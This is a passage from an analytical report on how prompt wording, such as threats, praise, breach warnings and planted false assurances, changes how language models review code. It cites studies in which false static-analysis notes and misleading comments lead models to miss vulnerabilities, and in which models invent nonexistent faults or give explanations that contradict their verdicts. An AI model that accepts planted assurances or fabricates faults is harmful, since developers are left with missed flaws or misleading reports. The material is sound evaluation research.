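| Surface issues | 30.4 | 31.4 | 34.8 |
| Hidden issues | 38.6 | 42.4 | 48.2 |
| All issues | 69.0 | 73.8 | 83.0 |

With the trust prompt, the agent reported more surface issues as well as more hidden ones, so the earlier trade of breadth for depth didn't recur. The agent probably reported more of both because it took more steps.

WUJI's data don't establish that threats fail to motivate AI agents, though the paper concludes that fear is "motivationally inert" for them and offers several explanations, including that models have no careers to protect. Under threats, the agent reported 3.8 more hidden issues per run than with the plain prompt, but results varied so much between runs that the 95% interval stretches from about 6 fewer to 14 more. The trust prompt's gain of 9.6 lies well inside that range, so the effect of threats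 could be just as large.

WUJI's test of the threats could not have given a significant result, however large the effect. It was the signed-rank test again, this time on five pairs of runs. Even if the threat prompt had done better in all five pairs, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The runs were also independent, so there was no reason to pair them. For the trust prompt, WUJI used a different test, which can reach significance with five runs on each side.

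The evidence for the contrast between trust and fear in the paper's title is also weaker than the title suggests. The agent took significantly more steps with the trust prompt than with threats (p = 0.010), but the difference in hidden issues was not significant (p = 0.249).

### Trust or a debugging method?

The trust prompt probably did change what the agent did, since 48 steps against 27.6 is a large difference. It doesn't follow that trust caused it. Besides the encouragement, the prompt contains a five-step debugging method. According to GitPedia, the agent should:

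1. List its failed attempts and look for what they have in common.
2. Read the error messages word by word, search, read the source code and verify its assumptions.
3. Ask whether it is repeating itself and whether it has found the root cause.
4. Try a fundamentally different approach, with clear criteria for success.
5. Ask why it didn't think of this earlier, then check for related issues.

The last step directly asks for hidden issues. The method also asks about the root cause, and WUJI counted documented root causes as a further sign of depth, finding nine out of nine with the trust prompt and none without it. An agent that follows these instructions will score well even if it ignores the statements about trust. In study 2, the threatened agent received some demands for thoroughness but no comparable method.

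WUJI lists this bundling as a limitation. It also states that "Fear does not produce rigor; structure produces rigor," which fits the evidence better than the paper's title does.

The threat text was also a poor stand-in for the *pua* prompt that people download. The real prompt has a debugging method that includes a seven-point checklist, a rule against claiming success without evidence, and an instruction to look for similar bugs after fixing one. Its makers report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 50% more hidden issues and made 50% more tool calls with it, again on nine scenarios with one run per scenario and condition. So a prompt with threats and a method seems to do roughly as well as one with trust and a method. The studies used different models and scenarios, and in each case the people reporting success had written the prompt, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it points to the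 method as the cause of the improvement.

Some of the *pua* scenarios had a known number of faults, so their results are more informative than a count of everything the agent reported. In one scenario with four bugs, the agent found all four with or without the prompt, but the prompt increased its steps from 9 to 14 and its time from 49 to 80 seconds. In a review of configuration files, the agent found all six issues with the prompt and only four without it.

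An experiment to separate the effects of motivation and method would need four prompts: a plain request, encouragement alone, the method alone, and both together. Adding threats, with and without the method, would bring the total to six. Much of the material already exists. The *pua* package includes an encouraging mode that its documentation describes as "same rules, opposite vibes", so researchers could test the same agent using one method under threats and under praise.

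### Errors made and errors found

The two papers measure different things, so their results can't be averaged or set against each other.

| | Deaconu and colleagues | WUJI, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a program or patch in one reply | Investigate existing code across files |
| Models | Five open models | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| What counts as an error | Failed tests and warnings in the model's own code | Problems the agent reported |
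| Independent check | Test suites and fixed rules | None reported |
| Result under pressure | Slightly lower correctness on competition problems, no clear change on bug reports | 10% more hidden issues, with an interval from 16% fewer to 36% more |

A threat could lead a model to report more doubtful faults when reviewing someone else's code even if it doesn't change the code the model writes, although the two tasks require some of the same knowledge. Only WUJI's paper is relevant to code review, and its counts don't rule out this possibility.

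Neither paper gives users a good reason to threaten a model, which is consistent with the finding that threats had little effect on question benchmarks. The LiveCodeBench result is the only evidence that threats do harm. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and none of the tests covers this year's leading agents.

The pressure prompt's demand for the highest standard didn't help either, although a direct request for effort had clearly improved essays and other writing. The threat may have cancelled the demand's effect. It's also possible that demanding quality improves prose more than programs, since a model can always polish prose, while a program either passes its tests or fails. Deaconu and colleagues didn't test the demand without the threat.

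Both coding papers also leave open how much of any effect comes simply from adding text. Neither used random text of the same length as a control, as Geng and colleagues did in their work on contradictory instructions. Deaconu and colleagues have a partial substitute, because their other tactics also add text. Their exchange prompt led to significantly fewer security warnings than their pressure prompt, so extra text alone is unlikely to explain the warnings. WUJI's paper has no such comparison, and its trust prompt comes with far more instructions than its threats do.

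The evidence that expressing trust helps is weaker than the evidence against pressure. *Emotional Framing as a Control Channel* compared neutral, supportive and threatening prompts that contained the same facts, and graded the answers on qualities such as accuracy and depth. Neutral prompts were generally the most reliable, and supportive ones made the results more variable. If a user wants an agent to look beyond the immediate bug, the evidence favors giving it a polite, specific instruction to check related code, then verifying what it reports.

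## Stating the cost of a missed vulnerability

Shahriar and colleagues gave models both faulty and sound code, warned them about the consequences of a missed flaw, and counted their false alarms. None of the experiments described so far did all three, and theirs is the closest existing test of whether a breach warning helps a model find vulnerabilities. On average, the warning hardly changed how many flaws the models caught, while a sentence about the consequences of false alarms made them miss many more flaws.

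### The experiment

Each prompt consisted of an instruction, a function and a fixed answer format. The researchers changed only the instruction, so any consistent difference in the verdicts had to come from its wording. The same system instruction told the model to act as a security reviewer throughout.

The researchers prefaced the plain request with either the breach warning (the loss framing) or the sentence about avoiding delays from false alarms (the gain framing). In two other prompts, they replaced the request with an instruction either to verify compliance with secure coding guidelines or to identify potential violations of them.

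The functions came from two collections. PrimeVul supplied 435 vulnerable functions in C and C++ and 435 benign counterparts, so the researchers could measure both recall and false positives. CleanVul supplied 970 vulnerable functions in Python and 1,242 in Java. It has no benign functions, so they could use it only to check whether changes in recall carried over to other languages.

The five open models were Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 Coder Next and Mistral Small 3. The three commercial models were GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All ran at a setting that makes their answers nearly repeatable. The researchers also repeated the experiment three times on 360 of the PrimeVul functions, leaving out Gemini because it was slow.

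The study used McNemar's exact test to check whether two opposed prompts differed in effect. The test counts only the functions whose verdict changed between the two prompts, and checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would allow. The difference in recall between the loss and gain framings was significant for every model in every language.

### A warning with almost no effect

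The table shows averages over the eight models on the C and C++ functions, calculated from the rates that Shahriar and colleagues report for each model.

| Prompt | Change in recall from plain | Change in false positive rate from plain | Recall minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | | | 4.1 points |
| Gain framing (false alarms cause delay) | −25.4 | −25.1 | 3.9 |
| Loss framing (missed flaws cause breaches) | −0.2 | +0.9 | 3.0 |
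| Verify compliance | −3.5 | +1.6 | −0.9 |
| Identify violations | +16.1 | +19.9 | 0.4 |

Compared with the plain request, the loss framing lowered recall by 0.23 points on average and the gain framing lowered it by 25.38. The gain framing therefore caused nearly all of the 25-point difference between them. An experimenter who had not tested the plain request might have credited the loss framing with the whole difference. The pattern was similar in Java and Python, where the loss framing raised average recall by about 2 points and the gain framing lowered it by about 19.

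All three commercial models followed this pattern to some degree.

| Model | Recall, plain | Recall, gain framing | Recall, loss framing | Loss minus gain, recall | Loss minus gain, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 90.09% | 69.05% | 90.53% | 21.48 points | 21.69 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.10% | 53.46% | 67.05% | 13.59 | 18.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.71% | 73.61% | 93.50% | 19.89 | 20.6 |

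Recall in some models changed more than the average of −0.23. With the warning, it fell by 6.7 points in Llama 3.3 and 6.1 in Claude, and rose by 7.7 in DeepSeek. DeepSeek is the only model in which the warning clearly increased detection in all three languages (by 9.5 points in Java and 11.2 in Python). But on the C and C++ functions, where non-vulnerable code was available for comparison, its false positive rate rose by 12.3 points, more than its recall.

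Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the warning had little effect because models already associate vulnerability detection with breaches, whereas smooth development is unusual to mention in a security review. This seems plausible, especially since the system instruction had already told the model to act as a security reviewer. Llama 4, GPT and Gemini may also have had little room to improve, since they flagged more than 90% of the faulty functions under the plain request. But Llama 3.3, DeepSeek and Qwen flagged only 33% to 52%, and the warning raised their recall by an average of just 1.3 points, so limited room for improvement can't be the whole explanation.

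The request to identify violations did raise recall, by 16.11 points over the plain request, but it changed the task rather than the stakes. It told the model to list potential violations, and the word "potential" sets a low bar for what to include. The false positive rate rose even more than recall, by nearly 20 points, so on average the models could barely tell faulty functions from sound ones.

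That prompt helped most with flaws that take some reasoning to find, such as dividing by zero or using memory after releasing it. Recall rose by 11.16 points for these and by 4.24 for flaws with a recognizable pattern, such as releasing the same memory twice. The models already caught most of the second kind. The gain framing reduced detection of both kinds about equally.

### Recall and false positives move together

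Shahriar and colleagues tested two versions each of three kinds of cue: the framing, the reputation of the code's author, and the result of an earlier check. With eight models, this gave 48 comparisons between an alarming and a reassuring prompt. They plotted the change in recall against the change in the false positive rate for each comparison and fitted a straight line to the points.

The slope was 0.994, with a 95% interval from 0.916 to 1.073, and the correlation was 0.965. So if an alarming prompt raised recall by 20 points over its reassuring counterpart, it typically also raised the false positive rate by about 20 points. The researchers compare the cues to a volume knob because they change how willing a model is to call code vulnerable without making it better at recognizing vulnerable code.

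Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had a recall of 73.10% and a false positive rate of 63.45% under the plain request. The corresponding z-values are 0.616 and 0.344. Their difference, d′, is 0.27, and the negative of their average, the criterion c, is −0.48. The same calculation for the other prompts gives this table.

| Claude Sonnet 4.6, C and C++ | Plain | Gain framing | Loss framing | Identify violations |
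|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 73.10% | 53.46% | 67.05% | 92.41% |
| False positive rate | 63.45% | 48.62% | 67.28% | 91.71% |
| Recall minus false positive rate | 9.65 | 4.84 | −0.23 | 0.70 |
| d′ | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| c | −0.48 | −0.03 | −0.44 | −1.41 |

The gain framing and the request for violations both shift the criterion a lot, but the warning barely changes it. With the gain framing, the criterion is close to zero and Claude flags about half of the functions. With the request for violations, it falls to −1.41 and Claude flags more than nine in ten.

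Discrimination also got worse with the warning, as d′ fell from 0.27 to −0.01. Claude still flagged about two-thirds of the functions, but it flagged a slightly larger share of the sound ones than of the faulty ones. Each d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the drop is only about twice its own standard error. This is weak evidence that the warning did harm, and it gives no support to the idea that the warning made Claude check more carefully.

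The slope near 1 between recall and false positives is partly a consequence of how hard the test was. Under the plain request, these models could barely tell faulty functions from sound ones, with recall exceeding the false positive rate by only 4 points on average and by 12 in the best model, Gemini. If a reviewer can't tell the two apart, anything that makes it flag more will raise both rates by the same amount. The results show that no cue gave these models an ability they had lacked, but not how a warning would affect a reviewer who was already good at the task.

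The task is difficult because each vulnerable function is paired with its repaired version, and the two can be almost identical. Changing `>` to `>=` in the length check fixes `set_name`, the function that stores a user's name. A reviewer who flags any code containing `strcpy`, a call often associated with vulnerabilities, will flag both versions and get only one right. Some evidence suggests that models also rely on surface features. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* found that a classifier trained only on classic code metrics, such as function length, did as well as leading language models at finding vulnerabilities. The models' predictions also tended to shift when the researchers changed a metric. The repair to `set_name` would leave most of these metrics unchanged.

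Some of the false positives may also be real bugs, because the benign function in a pair lacks the documented flaw but could contain another one. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) looked at alerts that newer models raised on files after a known vulnerability had been fixed. On average, 25% of those alerts were real bugs that the maintainers later repaired, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was 57.5%. The share in PrimeVul is probably lower, because a single function has fewer places for a second bug than a whole file does. Still, if a warning led a model to find an undocumented flaw in a "sound" function, Shahriar and colleagues would have counted the finding as an error.

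Mistral doesn't fit the pattern. With the warning, its false positive rate fell by 13 points while its recall fell by only 1, so recall went from 1.5 points below the false positive rate to 10.7 points above it. The researchers' measure of usefulness doesn't capture this because they compute it only for prompts that raise recall above its level with the plain request. If it held up, this would be the study's best result for a stakes statement. I would not put much weight on it, because Mistral may simply be erratic on this test. When asked to verify compliance, it flagged sound functions at a rate 15 points higher than faulty ones.

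### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Shahriar and colleagues compute recall from the models' verdicts alone, so they also read the locations and explanations to see whether the models had found the actual flaws.

The paper's fullest example comes from the test of author reputation rather than the breach warning. GPT 5.2 called nine faulty functions safe when given the plain request or told that a junior developer wrote them, but called all nine vulnerable when told that a principal security engineer did. All nine changes count as improvements in recall, but GPT 5.2 identified the actual flaw in only two cases and was partly right in two more. In the other five, its description of the flaw was clearly wrong.

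In one of those five, the real problem was that the program checks for duplicate names only in test versions, so duplicates can get through in the released version and crash it later. GPT reported instead that the code "stores pointers to loop variable", a memory error that the function doesn't contain. A developer who received this report would look for that error and might then dismiss the alert, leaving the real flaw in place.

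Nine functions in one model are a small sample. The researchers report wrong explanations in all eight models, but they don't report how often the breach warning produced them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a separate study of models that audit code, cites evidence that correct vulnerability verdicts often come with fabricated or unverifiable reasoning. So the recall figures for every prompt probably overstate how many flaws the models found.

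The answer format may have encouraged this. A model had to choose between safe and vulnerable, name a location, and give an explanation of no more than ten words, so it could not report a vague suspicion. A human reviewer given the same format might also flag the most suspicious line without being sure it was vulnerable.

### Authors and earlier verdicts

Framing had a larger average effect than the other cues. Shahriar and colleagues express each gap in recall as a percentage of the model's recall under the plain request. The gap averaged 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for the result of an earlier check and 18.4% for the author's reputation.

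The open models flagged more code when its author sounded less accomplished. Their recall was 18 points higher on average for the junior developer than for the security engineer. It was 24 points higher for a newcomer with a record of inefficient code than for a long-standing contributor known for making programs faster, although neither description concerns security. Claude's recall was nearly the same for the junior developer and the security engineer, but mentioning either one raised recall by about 10 points over the plain request and the false positive rate by about 15. Any added sentence about the author seems to have made Claude more likely to flag code.

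When the prompt included a verdict supposedly from an automated analysis, Claude's recall was 28 points higher if the verdict was VULNERABLE than if it was SAFE. Gemini's was 4 points higher. GPT's recall fell 9 points below its level with the plain prompt when the verdict was VULNERABLE. Shahriar and colleagues can't explain why some models respond in the opposite direction.

### Is a change in willingness a bias?

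Shahriar and colleagues describe these effects as cognitive biases. They count a model as susceptible if its recall or false positive rate differs at all between the alarming and reassuring versions of a prompt. This definition is too broad for the framing prompts, because a sensible reviewer could also count as susceptible.

Suppose a reviewer thinks that a function is faulty with probability p. A false alarm costs C_fp and a missed flaw costs C_miss, while correct verdicts cost nothing. If the reviewer flags the function, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp, since the flag does harm only if the code is sound. If the reviewer passes it, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

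p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a reviewer should flag code when the chance that it is faulty is above 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. For example, a function might have a 30% chance of being faulty. If a false alarm and a miss each count as a loss of 1, flagging the function has an expected loss of 0.7 and passing it has an expected loss of 0.3, so the reviewer should pass it. If a miss counts as a loss of 9, the expected loss from passing it rises to 2.7 while the expected loss from flagging it stays at 0.7, so the reviewer should flag it even though the estimated chance of a fault is still 30%.

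*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for any classifier and points out that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, a model that flags more code when the prompt mentions a breach, or less when it mentions delays, could be following the user's priorities.

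Some models can do this when a prompt clearly states how bad each kind of error is. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked in one query for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, and in another for a recommendation. They compared the answers to work out how heavily each model weighted a missed emergency relative to an unnecessary referral. They then put explicit ratios in the prompt, from a miss being a tenth as bad as a false alarm to 100 times as bad.

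GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the ratios closely across most of the range. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted with little or no reasoning. Even with no ratio in the prompt, the models treated missed emergencies as worse than false alarms, though how much worse varied by model and reasoning level. If they do the same in security reviews, that would help explain why a breach warning has so little effect, since it repeats a priority they already apply.

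These results are encouraging partly because the models were good at the task. Given a random patient who needed emergency care and a random patient who didn't, the models the researchers highlight assigned the higher probability to the right patient 95% to 99% of the time. A model that accurate can lower its threshold and catch many more emergencies with only a few extra false alarms. The models in the PrimeVul test lacked this ability, so lowering their threshold mostly meant flagging more code at random.

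We can also use the rule to check whether the changes in Claude's verdicts would have helped a user. The next table gives the total cost of Claude's errors on 100 faulty and 100 sound functions, where each false alarm has a cost of 1.

| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A miss costs 1 | A miss costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 90 | 306 |
| Gain framing | 95 | 467 |
| Loss framing | 100 | 364 |
| Identify violations | 99 | 160 |
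| Flag every function unread | 100 | 100 |

At a nine-to-one weighting, Claude's weighted error total is higher with the breach warning than with the plain request, the opposite of what a user who mentions a breach would want. The request for violations gives a much lower total, but flagging everything without reading it gives a lower one still. For DeepSeek, the warning reduces the nine-to-one total from 634 under the plain request to 577, because the model catches more flaws. At equal weights, DeepSeek's total rises slightly, from 95 to 100.

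The result in the last row depends on half of the functions being faulty. In a real project the share is far smaller, and flagging every function would overwhelm the developers with false alarms. But the comparison shows that a lower threshold helps a user much only if the reviewer can tell likely faults from unlikely ones.

The size of the response to the gain framing is also hard to defend as a sensible trade-off between delays and breaches. Llama 3.3 caught 52% of the flaws under the plain request and 11% after reading that false alarms cause delays. The model wasn't told that delays are worse than breaches, and false alarms cause delays in nearly every software project, so the sentence gave it very little information about this one. A user who mentioned delays in passing would probably be dismayed to learn that the model then missed about four-fifths of the flaws it would otherwise have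 caught.

Invented faults are also evidence against the charitable reading. A reviewer with a low threshold should say that a function seems risky and may deserve a second look. Naming a specific memory error that doesn't exist goes beyond that, even if the answer format left little room to express doubt.

Shahriar and colleagues asked only for verdicts, so their data can't show whether a framing changed the model's threshold or its estimate of p. A model that lowers its threshold after a breach warning is taking the user's stakes into account. But if the warning makes it more convinced that the code is faulty, it has made a mistake, because how bad a breach would be doesn't depend on whether this function contains a flaw. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) separates the two effects by asking for the model's belief before it sees the decision and again alongside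 its choice. It reports that untrained models fail even in simple decisions of this kind, where the prompt gives all the stakes.

A change in p can be a reasonable response to the cues about authors and earlier checks. An automated analysis that marks code as vulnerable is evidence, although the prompts didn't include the tool's accuracy. GPT's response is much harder to justify, and "bias" is a fair name for it, because a VULNERABLE verdict made GPT less likely to flag faulty code. For the framing effects, "change in willingness to flag" describes the results without assuming that every change is a mistake.

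### Single functions and ten-word answers

The models were given one function at a time, with no access to the rest of the program. Many flaws depend on what the calling code passes in, so some verdicts may have been impossible to get right. A warning about the cost of a missed vulnerability could not have led the models to check the calling code, because they had no way to open it.

The models also had no tools. If a model could test `set_name` and see the error, its estimate of p would be close to 1, and it would flag the function at almost any threshold. Framing might then matter much less, or it might instead affect whether the model runs the test.

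The ten-word limit on explanations kept the answers comparable, but the researchers acknowledge that it may have constrained the models' reasoning. They also did not measure effort, so the results would look the same if the warning had lengthened the reasoning of a model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro without changing its verdicts.

The near-zero average for breach warnings comes from a single sentence stating the consequences of a missed flaw. The researchers tried two versions of each kind of cue, but the second version changed the task. A warning that named the data at risk, or gave an explicit cost ratio as Yamin and colleagues did, might have a different effect.

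Newer versions have also replaced all three commercial models. If later models are better at distinguishing a vulnerable function from its repaired version, changing the threshold would help more than it did with these eight models, and recall and false positives might not move together as closely. Nobody appears to have repeated the framing test on later models.

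## Demands for strict review and assurances that the code is safe

A user can push a model towards strictness without mentioning consequences, by asking it to justify its verdict, repair what it finds, or decide whether the code may be released. This can lead to false alarms. Other prompts push towards leniency, often by reporting that the code has already passed a check, and can cause the model to miss flaws. Shahriar and colleagues found that a sentence about delays, or a verdict of SAFE from an automated analysis, made most models flag code less often.

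### Correct programs rejected

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short Python programs did what the accompanying descriptions said they should. Each of the more than 700 tasks had a correct version and a faulty one. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of small programming exercises, and from QuixBugs, a set of algorithms with known defects. The models could not run the programs.

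One prompt asked only for a yes-or-no verdict. Another also asked for a short explanation. The fullest prompt asked for the verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

Jin and Chen treat accepting a program as the positive result, so they call a rejected correct program a false negative. In this report it is a false positive, and the table converts their HumanEval results accordingly.

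| Model | False positives, verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Recall, verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 97.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 97.6% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 91.5% | 92.7% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 82.9% | 93.3% | 93.9% |
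| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 93.3% | 85.4% | 95.1% |

All five models rejected more correct programs on all three benchmarks when the prompt asked for a fix. GPT-4o changed the most, and its wrongful rejections on MBPP rose from 184 to 451. It had accepted only 19 faulty programs under the plain prompt, so it could catch at most 19 more when asked for a fix. With equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, asking for a fix is better only if a missed bug is at least 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

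Asking only for an explanation had a less consistent effect. Mistral rejected fewer correct programs on all three benchmarks, Gemini barely changed, and GPT-4o and Llama became much stricter.

These models did far better on this task than the models in the PrimeVul test did on theirs, but the fullest prompt still mostly changed their threshold for rejecting a program. On HumanEval, the request for a fix made Gemini readier to reject programs but no better at telling which ones were faulty. Its d′ was 2.03 with the verdict alone and 2.01 with the request for a fix, while the criterion c fell from −0.36 to −0.59.

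### Why fuller prompts led to more rejections

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 wrongful rejections. In 48%, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In 14%, the model added a requirement that the description didn't contain. In another 13%, it claimed an error at a boundary, such as `<` where the code needed `<=`, and in 12% it misread the description. The models rarely complained about style or speed.

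A model under pressure to name a fault might claim that the repaired `set_name` still has an off-by-one error, because such boundary errors are common in code like this.

According to Jin and Chen, the richer prompts reveal more possible problems but also make the models stricter. However, both fuller prompts asked for the verdict first, so a model that answers in that order can't have found the fault while explaining it. The wording may instead suggest that a fault is expected, since two of the three steps in the fullest prompt apply only to rejected programs. That can't fully explain the strictness, because the middle prompt asked for reasons whether the verdict was yes or no and still made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter.

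A prompt that asks for the analysis before the verdict might therefore work better. Jin and Chen cite earlier research in which this order outperformed simpler prompts, but they did not test it themselves.

The explanations were also poor evidence of careful checking. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty HumanEval program, its explanation described the right symptom 98% of the time, but the right kind of bug only 59% of the time. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of them it rejected a program while describing it as correct. Another copy of GPT-4o made all these judgments about the explanations, so the figures may not be exact.

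The overall rates of wrongful rejection may be overestimates because, as Jin and Chen acknowledge, a short description can have several reasonable readings, and the benchmark's "correct" program follows only one of them. This ambiguity wouldn't explain the increase, though, because the programs and descriptions were the same under every prompt.

### Testing the proposed fix

Jin and Chen propose a filter that uses the model's own fix as a test of its complaint. When a model rejects a program and offers a corrected version, the filter runs both on the benchmark's tests and on additional tests written by GPT-4o. There are four possible results:

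- If both programs pass and behave identically, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to an acceptance.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the model has broken a working program, and the filter again accepts the original.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter goes back to the benchmark's own tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

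Averaged over the five models, the filter cut the rate of wrongful rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. It also let through slightly more faulty programs. GPT-4o, for instance, accepted 1.8% of the faulty HumanEval programs with the filter and none without it.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the filter has access to the tests that come with the benchmark. A developer who had such tests could run them on the original program without a model. The results don't show how well the filter would work with only generated tests, which is when a reviewer would need it most.

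The idea behind it is still useful. If a model rejects the repaired `set_name`, but the model's own fix behaves the same as that version with names of 63, 64 and 65 characters, the complaint was probably unfounded. This comparison takes seconds and doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation sounds.

### "Block or approve"

Severe wording can also change which faults a model looks for. Kilo Code's *GLM-5.2's Code Reviews Are Only as Good as Your Prompt* describes a small test of the open model GLM-5.2 by Kilo, which makes a coding assistant. Kilo's staff built a task management program, planted bugs in it, and asked the model to review it with three different prompts. The casual prompt said the code seemed "pretty clean" and asked for an opinion. The second asked for real bugs and security issues, with attention to whether different parts of the program behaved consistently. The strict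 prompt read, "Review this repository as if you are blocking or approving a production PR." A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that awaits approval. Kilo ran each prompt at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

The wording hardly mattered in the first version of the program, where every run found between 13 and 15 of 16 planted bugs. The second version had 10 subtler bugs, and the runs found between 4 and 7 of them. Finding most of these bugs required understanding what the program was supposed to do. One let a user with an outdated copy of a task overwrite a newer one, and another recorded the wrong person in the log of changes.

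The strict prompt did slightly worse than the other two on these bugs. With this prompt, GLM-5.2 concentrated on security hardening and reported a hardcoded secret, weak protection of stored passwords and missing rate limits. These were real problems, but Kilo hadn't planted them, so finding them earned no credit. The strict review may therefore have been just as useful to someone who cared mainly about security.

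Kilo tested three prompts at three effort levels, apparently with one run per combination, which is too few to establish a small difference in scores. It also didn't count false alarms or include a fault-free program, so it measured only recall. The change in subject matter is more believable than the ranking, because it appears in what the reviews discussed. A user who writes "block or approve" asks for a strict review without saying what to be strict about, so the model may use a standard security checklist.

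An experiment on the personal blog Zonted illustrates how misleading single runs can be. The blogger had earlier reported that an audit scored 24% higher when the prompt said a job depended on it. The follow-up ran Claude Opus 4.8 once on each of three tasks under each of four prompts. One was a plain request, and the others mentioned a hoped-for promotion, a threatened job or a family that might go hungry. On the audit, the job-threat prompt now scored lowest, with 20 points compared with 24 for the plain request and 26 for the hunger prompt.

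The blogger also noted that a prompt stating stakes came first on each of the three tasks. Three of the four prompts stated stakes, so this would happen 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) even if the wording made no difference.

### Assurances and warnings from a tool

*Trusting the Tool* tested whether models accept false claims about code, and whether it matters if the claims are reassuring or alarming. The claims looked like notes from static analysis, which examines a program without running it. For each risky operation in a function, the notes listed the conditions that always hold when the program reaches that operation, and anything the function fails to guarantee.

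The researchers used pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from PrimeVul and gave the models one of six sets of notes:

| Notes | Functions that received them |
|---|---|
| None | Both versions |
| All true notes | Both versions |
| True notes about the operations affected by the repair | Both versions |
| True notes about other operations | Both versions |
| False assurance that a missing check exists | Vulnerable versions |
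| False warning that an existing check is missing | Repaired versions |

A model could refute any of the false notes by reading the function. For the faulty `set_name`, a false assurance might claim that line 3 rejects every name of 64 characters or more, when it rejects only names longer than 64.

The main comparisons are between false and true notes about the same operations, so the presence of a note alone can't explain the difference. The table gives the results for the first four model configurations.

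| Model | Vulnerable functions found, true notes | With false assurance | Repaired functions cleared, true notes | With false warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek flash, no reasoning | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| DeepSeek flash, reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen Plus, no reasoning | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances lowered the recall of DeepSeek's flash model by 11 points when it ran without reasoning. False warnings made the same model more accurate, because it searched for the supposedly missing check, found it and judged the function safe. False assurances also lowered V4 Pro's recall by 14 points, but the researchers tested it on only 29 vulnerable functions and the drop was not statistically significant.

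The researchers then wrote down their prediction and tested seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered recall in four of them, by 13 to 19 points. False warnings didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations. On average, the seven new models moved 11 points towards "safe" after a false assurance and 6 points away from "vulnerable" after a false warning. Greater willingness to flag code can't explain the second shift, because it would have produced more flags.

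The difference seems to arise partly because models check warnings more often than assurances. A warning that something is missing gives the model something to look for, whereas an assurance suggests that nothing is left to do. DeepSeek's flash model, run without reasoning, disputed false warnings in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. It could check both, since it refuted 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances when the researchers asked it in a separate request to compare every claim with the code.

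But in the same separate check, the model also rejected 45% of the true warnings, compared with only 2% of the true assurances. Some of its success against false warnings may therefore come from a tendency to reject warnings in general, which would be harmful when the tool is right.

The prompt may have encouraged trust as well. It described the analysis as "exact for this function's code", so accepting a note partly meant believing the instructions. This can't explain the asymmetry, because the same sentence came with the false warnings. Two models didn't fit the pattern. Qwen Plus disputed false assurances more often than false warnings, and Kimi K2.6, which flagged nearly everything, responded to neither.

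### More reasoning without better discrimination

*Trusting the Tool* also compared DeepSeek's flash model with and without reasoning, which bears on whether extra effort helps. Without any notes, reasoning had roughly the same effect as lowering the threshold for flagging code. It raised recall from 45% to 78%, but it also raised the false positive rate from about 27% to 64%, so recall minus the false positive rate fell slightly, from 18 points to 14.

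This happened when the model reviewed single functions at a low reasoning setting, without tools. With longer reasoning, the model mainly found more reasons to suspect a vulnerability, and those reasons applied to repaired functions almost as often as to vulnerable ones.

### Evidence that models resist misleading comments

False assurances do not always mislead models. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested eight kinds of misleading code comment, such as a claim that a security team had already approved the code. *Trusting the Tool* reports that the comments had no significant effect on frontier models in a benchmark of 100 samples.

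A benchmark of that size could miss a modest effect. For any one model and type of comment, a paired exact test gives a significant result only if at least six verdicts change, all in the same direction, so a loss of five points would go undetected. The 11-point loss in *Trusting the Tool* would probably have been detected, so the two results seem to differ.

The source of the claim may explain the difference. Programmers usually write the comments in their own code, and a security reviewer has good reason to doubt someone who vouches for their own work. The static-analysis notes came from the person requesting the review, who said they were exact. The studies also used different models and different code, so this explanation is only a guess.

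*When AI Agrees Too Much* also found that models generally flag a smaller share of vulnerable files when told in the prompt that the code is secure.

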